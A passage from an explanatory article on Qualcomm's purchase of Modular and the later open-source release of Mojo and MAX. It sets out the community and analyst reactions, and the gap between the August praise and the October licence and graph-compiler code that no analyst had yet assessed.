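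Modular's best reply is that Qualcomm has promised "expanded investment" in Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud, while a foundation wouldn't automatically pay for 150 engineers. A small chipmaker that can't afford its own compiler team may still be better off with well-funded software from a competitor than with neutral software that nobody has adapted to its chip. A company the size of AMD can afford to support both.

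### Reactions before and after the code appeared

Some users were uneasy about the purchase from the start. In *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, a thread on Modular's forum, Kausch wrote that Qualcomm "hasn't had a pro open-source image so far" and worried about hobbyists and tiny start-ups. Kausch added that the special limits for non-NVIDIA chips would become "weird" once MAX supported Qualcomm's. Modular replied that it would still open-source Mojo that year, and put off the other questions until a community meeting. Lattner promised "a new era in open software development for Qualcomm" in a statement quoted in *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (Tsai, 2026).

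By August 18, Modular had opened Mojo and dropped the device limits, which addressed much of Kausch's concern. Analysts responded well. NAND Research, which discloses that it works with technology companies and may have worked with some it covers, concluded that Qualcomm had chosen open infrastructure over the "walled-garden" many had feared. It added that Qualcomm still had to show that Modular was independent enough to attract contributions from competitors. Peddie thought the strategy was strong but some of the coverage was "slightly breathless", and expected the result to depend on the next 18 months of work on libraries. Readers of Tsai's blog mostly argued about Swift, Lattner's earlier language.

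In August, the analysts were reacting to the open-source release of Mojo and a promise about MAX. None of them had seen the October licence or the graph compiler's source code, so their approval doesn't cover either.

The MAX release attracted much less attention. OpenNET covered it on October 25 in a report mostly about Mojo 1.2. Tsai had linked to Hacker News discussions of both Mojo announcements in August, but the index of Modular's posts lists no Hacker News points for either October 22 post. By early December, there was no sign of an analyst's assessment of the published code or a public response from a competing chipmaker.
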